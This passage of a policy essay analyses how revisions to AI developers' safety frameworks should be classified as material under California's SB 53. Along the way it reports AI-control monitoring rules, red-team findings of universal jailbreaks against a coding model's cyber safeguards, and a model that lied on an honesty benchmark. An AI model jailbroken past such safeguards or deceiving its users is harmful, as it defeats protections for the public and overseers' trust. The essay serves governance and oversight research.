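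OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of that framework since. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classified Astra as Critical and linked to the April 2025 framework for the threshold. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it gave guidelines for safety cases before training and wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". The most recent account of the new rules is an 18 November post on how OpenAI manages risk at each stage from training to release.

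We can therefore compare OpenAI's old and new practices, though there is no new framework text to compare with the old. Before the attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered most dangerous. By its own account, it did not monitor "all inference and training runs using tools" (inference means running a trained model). From August, it required monitoring for "all RL [reinforcement learning] training and evaluations involving tools" on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. It also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

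The new system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment that used tools and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It also believed that it should train frontier models with "no live internet access".

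These rules go further than the April 2025 framework, which requires safeguards during development only for models that reach the Critical level. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, so the framework did not require OpenAI to monitor Sol-level models during training. For Astra, the new rules partly fulfill a promise OpenAI had already made.

The Next Web was sceptical, noting that OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the Preparedness Framework in July and that, until the new version appeared, "the only number anyone can hold OpenAI to is the 20%", its estimate of the computing power that monitoring uses. That number is a poor test because OpenAI says the amount varies substantially between workloads. The 30-minute limit on deciding whether to pause is more important and easier to check, but it also leaves OpenAI some room because OpenAI only "expects" staff to pause.

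California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further. In November he sued OpenAI over the attack, which he blamed on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that it had worked extensively and transparently to address the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a challenge every major AI lab had identified. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53, so the case may end without a ruling on what counts as a material modification.

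If OpenAI wrote its new rules into its framework, the edit would be material under all three tests. Readers would care about it, it would strengthen protection, and it would concern safeguards, incidents and internal use (subjects 3, 8 and 10). But California's 30-day duty applies when a developer modifies its framework, and a post on the company's website isn't obviously a modification. OpenAI has published reasons for the new rules but no new framework, and the law was designed to prevent the reverse.

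The eventual text could also be weaker than the announcement in places. OpenAI wrote in November that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether a model's protections are enough. If the eventual text used this looser wording in place of the April 2025 framework's description of the group's regular role, the edit would count as a weakening under subject 9, even if the document were much stricter about monitoring.

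### Where the tests agree and where they split

The effect-based column compares commitments, and the numbers refer to the ten statutory subjects.

| Revision | Reader-based test | Effect-based test | Listed-subject test | After SB 53 took effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Material | Material: weaker on persuasion and on rivals' releases | Clause on rivals: material (3, 4). Persuasion: probably not | No |
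| Anthropic, May 2025 | Material | Material: weaker against insiders, though Anthropic considers the added risk insignificant | Material (7) | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Material | Material: stronger where it adds risks. Reworded thresholds need comparing one by one | Thresholds and misalignment: material (2, 10). Manipulation: probably not | No |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Material | Material: weaker on pausing, stronger on reporting | Material (2, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10) | Yes, with reasons published the same day |
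| Anthropic, April 2026 | Threshold: material | Depends on what the old threshold meant | Threshold: material (2) | Yes, with reasons published |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Material once in the text | Material once in the text: stronger on monitoring | Material once in the text (3, 8, 10) | Yes, with reasons but no new framework |

The test results agree most clearly on Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. It changed the conditions under which a model has to wait, it concerned dangers that SB 53 covers, and both the old and new wording were clear enough to compare. OpenAI's clause on rivals has the same features and gets the same result.

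The listed-subject test gives a different result from the other two when a danger falls outside the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, as happened with persuasion and harmful manipulation. California could fix this by treating the addition or removal of any risk domain as material, since a developer that puts a danger in its framework has already decided that it belongs there.

The effect-based test can give different results for Anthropic's exclusion of insiders, depending on whether it measures risk or compares commitments. The commitment plainly became weaker, but how much this matters depends on how likely an employee is to steal a model compared with a user finding a jailbreak. A developer that measures risk will use its own estimate and may find that the change isn't material. Comparing commitments avoids relying on that estimate, though the developer can still publish it to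 justify the change.

A revision's effect is also hard to judge when the original wording is ambiguous. After the April 2026 clarification, nobody outside Anthropic could establish whether the threshold had moved, because the old sentence had two reasonable meanings. The listed-subject test still worked, since it only requires someone to notice that the sentence is about a threshold. This is its main practical advantage over the effect-based test, and it matters most for frameworks with vague commitments.

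Each published revision touched at least one of the ten subjects, so a simple list of those subjects would have caught every revision. But SB 53 requires a justification for the material modification, and OpenAI could have justified the clause on rivals without mentioning persuasion, on the ground that only the clause was material. A duty to explain every substantive change in a revision that contains a material one would prevent this.

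The developers' own labels were a worse guide to materiality than any of the tests, as Anthropic's uses of "minor" show. But all six revisions are prominent, so they can't show how often the tests would flag trivial edits as material. Measuring that would require classifying a long run of ordinary changes, such as the typo corrections in version 3.4.

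## Changes made in pieces, in other documents or without any edit

Each of the six revisions came with a new document or an announcement, so outsiders knew where to look. A commitment can also weaken through several edits that each look trivial, through an edit to another document, or without any edit. Comparing a framework's newest version with the previous one will miss most of these cases.

### Small steps and the choice of baseline

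Suppose the invented developer had started with evaluations every three months, and a regulator treats any change of up to three months in that interval as routine. Over two years, the developer makes four edits. The last column assumes training compute quadruples every three months.

| Version | Interval | Change from last version | Change from original | Growth in compute between evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
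| Original | 3 months | | | 4 times |
| First edit | 5 months | 2 months | 2 months | about 10 times |
| Second edit | 7 months | 2 months | 4 months | about 25 times |
| Third edit | 9 months | 2 months | 6 months | 64 times |
| Fourth edit | 12 months | 3 months | 9 months | 256 times |

No edit exceeds the allowance when compared with the version just before it, so the developer never has to explain why it now tests its models once a year instead of four times. The second edit would already exceed the allowance if it were compared with the original version.

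Small steps only work if the rule has an allowance. A strict comparison of commitments would catch the first edit, but the list of routine exceptions that it needs lets small allowances back in. The 10% rule for nuclear plants has the same weakness. If each change starts from the radiation dose that the last one left, seven changes can use up more than half of a 20-rem gap:

20 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 9.6 rem remaining

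The fixed ceiling that the NRC's staff also proposed would stop this.

In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), SEC staff tell companies and auditors to consider each misstatement in financial statements separately and then all of them together. The staff also tell them to consider errors from earlier years, because an error that is immaterial in any one year can become material after recurring for several. The bulletin is staff guidance, not a Commission rule, and it concerns errors, whereas a developer may lawfully lengthen its testing interval. But small changes to a framework can also add up to a material one.

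The staff also limit how far one item can cancel another. If a company materially overstates its revenue, its accounts are misleading even if an equal overstatement of expenses leaves profit unchanged. Companies should take particular care before offsetting a precisely measurable error with an estimated one. The invented developer might argue that its yearly evaluations are more thorough than the quarterly ones. Anyone can count the lost evaluations, but the gain in thoroughness is an estimate. The developer can use that gain to justify the change, but it shouldn't make the change count as smaller.

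The best baseline is the last version in which the developer publicly justified its position on the commitment being changed. If the baseline were always the original version, almost any edit would exceed the allowance after enough years. Using the version from a year earlier would be worse, since a developer could make one small edit a year indefinitely. In the example, the second edit would require a justification for the whole move from three months to seven. Seven months would become the new baseline, and the fourth edit, five months beyond it, would require another. Each commitment needs its own baseline, because otherwise publishing reasons for a new risk domain would also reset the baseline for evaluations.

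SB 53 refers to "a material modification" and has no rule for a series of edits. The Attorney General could argue that the four edits together made one modification, and the developer would answer that each was separate. The yearly review would be a natural time to consider them together. SEC guidance (2017) is similar for contracts. If an existing agreement becomes material, the company doesn't have to file an immediate report, but it must include the agreement with its periodic report for the period in which that happened.

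### Requirements that move elsewhere

Suppose the invented developer's framework requires misuse filters that block 95% of attacks in a set test. The developer then updates the framework to require "filters that meet our Safeguards Standard", an internal document that contains the same figure, so the requirement is initially unchanged. Six months later, the safety team lowers the figure to 80% without editing the framework, so four times as many attacks can get through.

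A short clause would prevent this by stating that if a framework relies on another document to set a requirement, that part of the document belongs to the framework, so changing it changes the framework. The clause should cover only the parts a reader needs to know what the developer has promised, so that developers don't have to publish their laboratory manuals. They could still redact details that would help attackers, as SB 53 already allows.

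When a developer moves a requirement to a roadmap, it usually stops being a requirement. In February 2026, Anthropic was open about replacing its promise to pause, but a less open developer could call such a move a reorganization. If that developer later dropped the goal from the roadmap, it would not be modifying a promise, because the promise would already be gone. A law should therefore treat moving a commitment into a nonbinding document as deleting it, even if the wording stays the same.

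### Redefined terms

Definitions in a glossary can affect rules throughout a framework. Suppose the invented developer defines "meaningful help" to a novice as raising the success rate on a laboratory task to at least 1.5 times the rate with internet access alone. In a trial, 10% of novices succeed with the internet alone and 17% with the model, a ratio of 1.7, so the model has reached the biology threshold. The developer then changes 1.5 to 2 in the glossary. The sentences on the threshold, the filters and the security of the weights stay the same, but the model no longer needs the filters or the stronger security.

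A marked-up copy would show one changed number near the end of the document. To show why the change matters, the developer should list every provision that uses the redefined term and classify the edit by its effect on them. For the change from 1.5 to 2, the list would include the rule against releasing the model without safeguards, so the edit would plainly be material.

Outsiders can also change a definition without meaning to. If a threshold depends on a public benchmark, the benchmark's owners may release a new version with harder questions, and the same score will then mean something different. A framework should name the benchmark version it uses, so that switching to another requires an edit.

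### The same words, read differently

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that the release violated the Preparedness Framework, and therefore SB 53, because OpenAI had not implemented the misalignment safeguards that the framework required at that level. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company was "confident" it had complied.

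OpenAI had addressed the point in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model. It wrote that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal deployment of a High model needed these safeguards. OpenAI said the "intended meaning" was that the safeguards are necessary only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

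The choice of reading matters here because OpenAI acknowledged in the same report that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in the proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

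Nolan quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article that presents the Midas Project's findings, that thezvi and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing its reading on the day of the release. But a note in a report on one model doesn't amend the framework, and OpenAI left the rewording to later versions. Whether OpenAI violated the framework depends on whether its reading or the critics' is right. The 30-day duty doesn't apply in either case, because OpenAI didn't edit the framework.

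The duty to comply with the framework could apply. In February, OpenAI had not yet published its separate Governance Framework, so the Preparedness Framework was probably the one SB 53 required. The law's good-faith exemption protects only statements, so it wouldn't excuse a failure to comply. A court might still hesitate to penalize a company for breaking a rule that it found unclear.

The remedy is to treat a narrowing interpretation as an amendment, which the developer must publish in the framework before relying on it. OpenAI would then have had to add the condition about autonomy, with its reasons, before 5 February. If the old wording really was ambiguous, the company would have needed only a sentence and a short explanation to do this.

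Developers can also narrow a rule by deciding that it doesn't cover a particular model. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the same benchmark. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

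A dispute over Google is less clear. Its framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it released a new version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Deep Think uses more computing time on each question. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied, and later added that Google had run more. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that the new Deep Think was already running on it. This is plausible, but Google hasn't confirmed it.

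### Waivers, including those nobody grants

xAI described its decision as a question of scope, but it had much the same effect as a waiver. For codes of ethics, Item 5.05 of Form 8-K requires companies to disclose waivers as well as amendments. If a company excuses one of its top officers from a relevant part of the code, it must disclose the nature of the waiver, the officer's name and the date, as the Securities Law Blog explains. The deadline is the same as for amendments.

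Item 5.05 also covers implicit waivers, which occur when an executive officer learns of a material departure from the code and the company fails to act within a reasonable time. Without this provision, a company could avoid disclosure by never formally granting a waiver.

The same thing can happen with a safety framework. Suppose the invented developer's training compute has grown fourfold, but the Frontier Risk Team is too busy to run the evaluations that are now due. The chief executive learns of this on 1 June and has done nothing by 15 July. Nobody has approved an exception, yet the developer has gone six weeks without applying its own rule.

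Under SB 53, a developer that misses the evaluations violates its duty to comply with its framework, even if someone approved missing them. But the act imposes no general duty to disclose the violation, and the developer has a reason not to disclose it, since doing so would amount to an admission. In securities law, by contrast, Item 5.05 requires companies to disclose waivers but doesn't prohibit them.

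Using an exception that the framework allows doesn't violate the duty to comply with it. When OpenAI's leadership accepts a remaining risk under the Preparedness Framework, it is following the framework, although the public may still want to know about the decision.

A disclosure rule for frameworks should cover every decision not to apply a requirement, including decisions the framework permits, and every known departure that the developer leaves uncorrected. The disclosure should identify the requirement, the model, the date and any substitute safeguard. Disclosure shouldn't excuse a violation, because companies could then break any promise by publishing a short notice. An attorney general could still reasonably seek a smaller penalty from a developer that reported its own departure.

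### Wording too loose to need amending

If a framework is vague enough, the developer never needs a waiver. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the April 2025 version because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. The post concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much room for judgment this leaves. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against one of the model's main safeguards against cyber misuse, and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. Within 200 attempts, it worked on roughly 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests. OpenAI said it would fix the jailbreaks its testers had found, but did not delay the release to do so. It judged the remaining risk from undiscovered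 jailbreaks "sufficiently minimized", mainly because they would be hard to find and because users who found one would still face monitoring.

OpenAI may have been right, but if "sufficiently" has no fixed meaning, the company could release its next model with twelve known jailbreaks instead of six without editing its framework.

A legal minimum standard would solve this problem most directly. A lighter remedy would be for each developer to publish a list of the values it currently uses to apply its loose terms, such as how many unresolved jailbreaks it will accept at release. The developer could revise the list, but each revision would count as an edit to the framework. The list would have to be compulsory for every large developer, because a voluntary one would again put the most precise developers at a disadvantage.

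### What outside monitors can find

The Midas Project tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, and violations of them, on a public dashboard called Watchtower. It found that Anthropic had removed several voluntary commitments from the transparency hub on its website, apparently without notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Anthropic had made these commitments with the Biden administration in 2023, including promises to share information about managing AI risks and research on bias.

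Edits can also appear in official filings. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. The statement had changed six times over nine filings, according to Dagens' *OpenAI drops ‘safely’ from mission statement after for-profit restructuring*. OpenAI has said that the phrasing evolved but the underlying goal stayed the same.

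Neither document was a safety framework, so these cases are only indirect evidence of how developers treat the texts that the state laws cover. They suggest that developers can drop safety language without announcing it, and that outsiders who keep old copies can discover the change.

Testing a model can sometimes reveal a change in practice that comparing documents can't. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that repeatedly asks models about more than 400 social issues and records which requests they refuse. They found evidence that it can detect unannounced changes to the companies' policies. A similar system might detect a weaker misuse filter, but it couldn't detect a skipped evaluation or a lapse in weight security, because neither changes a model's answers.

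Finding such changes requires access to the company. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose first assessments will focus on models during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, can publish unfavorable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. If he is right, the pledge became narrower as OpenAI carried it out.

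### Effect and motive

Monitors can often establish what a change did, but they rarely have evidence of why the company made it. Ebrahim argued that the new mission statement signaled that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety. The missing word is consistent with both that explanation and OpenAI's. Gallagher writes that Anthropic designed its compliance framework for SB 53 to be easy to pass. Her evidence is that the document defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. That is evidence of how little the framework requires, but not of what Anthropic intended.

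Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky also said he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. His is a rare account from inside a company, and it is good evidence that developers have a motive to read their thresholds generously, but it doesn't show that Anthropic did so.

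A result just inside a limit is also ambiguous. After Grok Code Fast 1, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49% on the honesty benchmark, where the limit was 50%. xAI might have adjusted the model until it passed, or made a slightly more honest model. Only xAI's training and testing records could show which happened.

The SEC's staff say management's intent can be significant evidence that a misstatement is material, because managers who manipulate earnings presumably expect investors to care about the result. But they don't think intent itself makes a misstatement material. A framework law could treat intent the same way. The invented developer's four edits should count together even if each had an honest reason, such as a shortage of staff. If an internal message showed that the developer had split one large change into four to stay within the allowance, that would be strong evidence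 that the company expected readers to object, and a good reason for a larger penalty.

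## Who classifies a change, by when, and what happens in doubt

Outsiders rarely learn why a company changed its framework or whether anyone there thought the change was important. A fixed amendment procedure would leave a record of both. The procedure has to specify who decides whether a change is material and what that person should do when unsure.

### From draft to publication

Suppose the head of testing at the hypothetical developer wants to move evaluations to the six-month schedule. She drafts the new wording and gives her reasons. A colleague compares the draft with the baseline and lists every commitment that differs. Someone then classifies each difference, and the developer records the class and the reasons for it. Whoever has authority over that class of change approves it, and the developer publishes the new text or files it with a regulator.

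The old and new versions have to be compared before the changes are classified, because people who write a revision tend to describe its themes and overlook individual commitments. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced seven developers' commitments through twelve revisions. For eight of these revisions, which contained 392 material changes, the company gave some account of what had changed. The companies left out 30% of the changes, and for another 34% they gave the general topic but not what had changed or in which direction.

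Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so every twelve. Microsoft describes this in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". OpenAI added a footnote to its April 2025 framework under which models fine-tuned from one below the High level ordinarily need no extra safety measures. OpenAI does not mention the footnote in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

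A marked-up copy shows changes that a written summary may omit, but someone still has to sort the material changes from the editorial ones. The marked-up copy of version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy showed all five material changes that Zhu found, while Anthropic's written summaries omitted one and gave only the topic of another. Six of the fifteen marked passages were editorial.

The developer should write the record before anyone approves the change, because the reasons are easy to improve afterward. The developer should also have a set place to keep it. In 2024, Anthropic admitted a lack of clarity about "how and where we should note any changes" to its placeholder evaluations, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

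### Four possible classifiers

The drafter knows most about a change but usually wants it to go through quickly and tends to see it as an improvement. In September 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability thresholds. One threshold had referred to AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate, but the new version refers only to "historical rates".

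Zhu found that companies' accounts of their changes failed to fully identify 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. The accounts completely left out 33% of weakened commitments and 30% of strengthened ones, so companies seem to be vaguer about weakening a commitment but not to hide it much more often. Zhu doesn't infer intent, and a drafter's enthusiasm for a new safeguard could produce the same pattern.

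A compliance or legal officer can look at the whole document and is less attached to any one edit than the person who drafted it. But the officer relies on the drafter to explain what a technical change does, and works for a company that may prefer not to justify the change publicly. At a minimum, the officer should not report to the executive responsible for release dates.

An outside auditor can read internal records, as Illinois will require from 2028, but normally arrives after the change has taken effect. An auditor who wants the company's business next year also has a reason to be lenient. As a remedy, Anthropic proposed in an October 2026 submission to California that the independent assessors it wants to check developers' safety claims be paid from a common fund run by the state, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*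 (2026). OpenAI proposed yearly audits of whether companies follow their published rules and legal obligations, separate from technical assessments of their models. Such an audit could easily include a sample of the changes a company had classified as minor.

A regulator has no stake in a product release and can compare how different companies classify similar edits. But it knows much less about each company than the company does, and it may lack the expertise to judge a technical change quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's policy proposals, argues that such a system depends on threshold definitions and assessor institutions that still have to be built, largely by policymakers.

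The compliance officer should classify each change after hearing from the drafter, and anyone on the safety team should be able to move it into a stricter class. The auditor should check past decisions. The regulator should publish examples and correct mistakes, as the FDA does for drug safety plans. This would also help with disputes over wording, such as the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve such disputes before a model's release.

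### The cost of each error

Whoever classifies a change can mistake an immaterial change for a material one, which delays a correction and clutters the published record. They can also mistake a material change for an immaterial one, which can hide a weakened commitment from people who rely on it.

Let p be the probability that a change is material, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the officer treats the change as material, the expected cost is F multiplied by the probability that it is immaterial, or (1 − p)F. If the officer treats it as immaterial, the expected cost is pM. The officer should therefore treat it as material when:

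pM > (1 − p)F

Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + M) > F, so the rule is:

p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm (F = 1, M = 20), the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%. An officer who sees a 10% chance that a change is material should treat it as material, even though it probably isn't.

These numbers are invented, and the right ones depend on the duty. In the table, M stays at 20 and only the weight given to a false alarm changes.

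| Duty | F | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| A line in the changelog | 0.05 | about 0.25% |
| A published justification | 1 | about 4.8% |
| Prior approval and a waiting period | 10 | about 33% |

At a cut-off of 0.25%, deciding whether a change belongs in the changelog is hardly worth the effort, so the developer should log every change. A complete log also makes misses less harmful, because readers can find a misclassified change themselves. If this reduces M from 20 to 5, the cut-off for a justification rises to about 17%.

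The formula also shows why a company shouldn't set the cut-off alone, because false alarms burden the company while most of the harm from a miss falls on the public. If the company expects nobody to notice a miss, it might treat M as equal to F, which gives a cut-off of 50%.

Past revisions can help estimate p. Developers sometimes replace a published framework without giving it a new version number, presumably because they consider the edits trivial. Zhu found nine such replacement files and listed sixteen differences from the originals. Two of the sixteen, or 12.5%, were material. Both were in Meta's framework, and one narrowed its scope to exclude models that merely match the current frontier. Sixteen differences are too few for a reliable rate, but 12.5% is far above 4.8%. A developer's view that an edit is too small for a new version number is therefore a poor reason not to explain it.

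### Notice before, during or after a change

Developers should publish every change by the day it takes effect, as Anthropic does with its policy, rather than up to 30 days later, as California allows.

Companies should give earlier notice of changes that weaken a commitment, so that people can object while the old rule still applies. A waiting period also makes it harder for a company to loosen a rule just before a model would violate it, when the pressure to release is greatest and outsiders have the least time to respond.

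Tightening a safeguard quickly seldom requires an amendment, because a framework sets a minimum and staff can do more. Suppose the invented developer's safety team discovers on a Friday evening that users can get around a misuse filter. The team can start reviewing suspicious accounts that night without amending the framework. It would need an amendment only if the framework prevented a fix, for instance by requiring the company to use the faulty filter.

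An emergency exception should let two senior officers approve a better filter immediately. The developer would publish the change within five business days, without details that would help attackers, and the board would review it within 30 days. The exception should cover only the better filter. If the team cancels biology tests to make time for this work, the cancellation has to go through the normal procedure.

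Emergency measures should also have an end date, published at the start. Otherwise removing one would count as a weakening and require advance notice, which might make staff hesitate to introduce it. When a rule urgently needs loosening, perhaps because a filter is blocking doctors during an outbreak, a disclosed waiver for those users is safer than a hurried edit that applies to everyone.

### What others have proposed

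Few detailed proposals exist for classifying framework changes. The most useful is the set of rules Zhu wrote for the study of past revisions. Under these rules, a change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strongly the commitment binds, what the developer discloses, or what happens as a result. Replacing "will" with "aim to" is therefore material. So is dropping an item from a list introduced by "including", because such a list defines what the commitment covers. Dropping an item introduced by "for example" isn't material if the rule stays the same.

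An AI model applied the rules to 710 commitments three times. Its classifications of materiality agreed closely across the runs, scoring 0.92 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is encouraging, but all three runs used the same model, and no person other than Zhu classified the changes independently.

Zhu also proposes an "enumeration duty", which would require developers to list every material change and its direction in a form that readers can check against the text. California's SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes, but this hasn't led them to list every one. In revisions published after the law took effect, company accounts failed to fully identify 67% of material changes, compared with 60% before. The comparison covers only eight revisions, so it doesn't show that the law made disclosure worse.

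In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR asked how companies would keep changes to their policies from happening "in a rushed or opaque way". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that METR doesn't present as a recommendation, partly answers this. Under the template, every update needs a version number, a date, a changelog and approval from the staff who oversee risk and those who provide independent assurance. The template repeats California's rule on material modifications but doesn't define what counts as one, and its section on updates has no exception for emergencies.

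METR's director, Chris Painter, warned that the greater flexibility of version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework could have a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. That is a good reason to count small changes together.

Gallagher suggests financial accounting as a model. An expert nonprofit writes American accounting standards under SEC supervision, so companies don't write the rules that auditors check them against. A similar body for AI could also define material changes.

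Press accounts of OpenAI's August 2026 request to California and of the two companies' October submissions mention no proposal for classifying framework changes. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state to add monitoring and cybersecurity requirements to SB 53.

### A sample definition

The following definition is a construction, put together to show how the parts could fit. No legislature or company has adopted it.

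1. A change is editorial if it only corrects spelling, grammar or punctuation, alters layout or numbering, repairs a link or cross-reference, or renames a team or document. It must leave every commitment, threshold and procedure as it was. No other change is editorial.
2. A change is presumptively material if it adds, removes or rewords a commitment about any of these subjects:
   - risk domains or capability thresholds
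   - when evaluations take place and what they must cover
   - safeguards, including security for model weights
   - decisions to release a model, use it internally or halt its development, and who makes or reviews them
   - outside assessment and publication
   - amendments to the framework

The developer can rebut the presumption that a change is material only by showing in its record that the old and new texts require the same thing in every situation. Any other change is material if it leaves the developer less able to carry out a commitment, or if the old text required a test, a safeguard or a halt in at least one possible situation where the new text does not. All remaining changes are ordinary. The developer measures each change against the last version in which it published its reasons for that commitment. A change to a definition, to another document that sets a requirement, or to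 the developer's interpretation of its own text counts as a change to every commitment it affects. Before approving any change, the developer records the old and new wording, the class, the reasons, any staff objections, and whether each commitment became stronger, weaker or both. It publishes this record in its changelog by the day the change takes effect, with only the redactions the law allows. A material change also needs a full public justification. If it weakens a commitment, it needs board approval and takes effect 30 days after publication. Urgent tightening can take effect immediately, with publication within five business days and board review within 30 days. When in doubt, the developer publishes a justification if there is more than one chance in twenty that the change is material, and follows the procedure for weakened commitments if there is more than one chance in three that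 it is a material weakening.

Zhu's rules supplied much of the list of subjects, the closed list of editorial changes and the record of each change's direction. The three classes resemble the FDA's, and the test of whether a developer can still carry out its commitments comes from nuclear emergency plans. The cumulative rule adapts the SEC staff's approach to small accounting errors. This version of the doubt rule uses the table's invented costs, so a legislature would need to choose its own costs.

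Applied to the invented developer's five edits, the definition gives these results:

| Edit | Class | Reason | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | Editorial | On the closed list | Log it |
| New team name | Editorial | On the closed list, because staff, powers and reporting line stay the same | Log it and state that only the name changed |
| Six-month testing schedule | Material, both stronger and weaker | Changes when evaluations take place | Justify it, get the board's approval and give 30 days' notice |
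| Higher biology threshold | Material, weaker | Changes a capability threshold | Justify it, get the board's approval and give 30 days' notice |
| Harmful manipulation added | Material, stronger on paper | Adds a risk domain | Justify it and explain who will do the work; it can take effect at once |

The stricter treatment applies to the testing schedule because a change that strengthens a commitment in one respect and weakens it in another counts as a weakening, as in Zhu's rules.

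### Objections to the sample

A detailed procedure could make frameworks too rigid. Holden Karnofsky, who led development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that AI changes quickly and that binding commitments can tie a company to measures that don't improve safety. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits rather than strongly presume that change is bad.

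The sample allows any change, but it could hold a developer to a wasteful requirement for another month, and labeling a sensible change "weaker" in a public log may attract undeserved criticism. A month's delay seems acceptable for thresholds and safeguards, where a mistake could do serious harm. It would be harder to defend for the choice of individual tests, so the list covers what evaluations must examine but not which tests the developer uses.

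The second objection is legalism. Karnofsky warns that staff who consider a requirement unreasonable may try to meet its letter and neglect its spirit. A closed list of editorial changes makes this easier. A company could rename a team in March, correctly log the change as editorial, and cut the team's budget in April without editing the framework. Audits would not necessarily help because, as Gallagher notes, a company can easily pass an audit against weak standards. Under the sample, a company must explain how its promises changed, but those promises may have been poor to begin with.

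Most seriously, companies could respond by promising less. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had viewed later revisions as its critics do. Gallagher finds that Anthropic's statutory framework is much thinner than its voluntary policy, which also suggests that companies write less when the law binds them to it.

The evidence from revisions is more reassuring. Zhu counted 173 new commitments across the twelve revisions, 83 from Meta's 2026 framework and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, both published after SB 53 took effect. However, Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and California, unlike the sample, doesn't make developers wait before weakening a promise. A legislature worried about discouraging promises could drop the wait and keep the complete log, which burdens developers very little.
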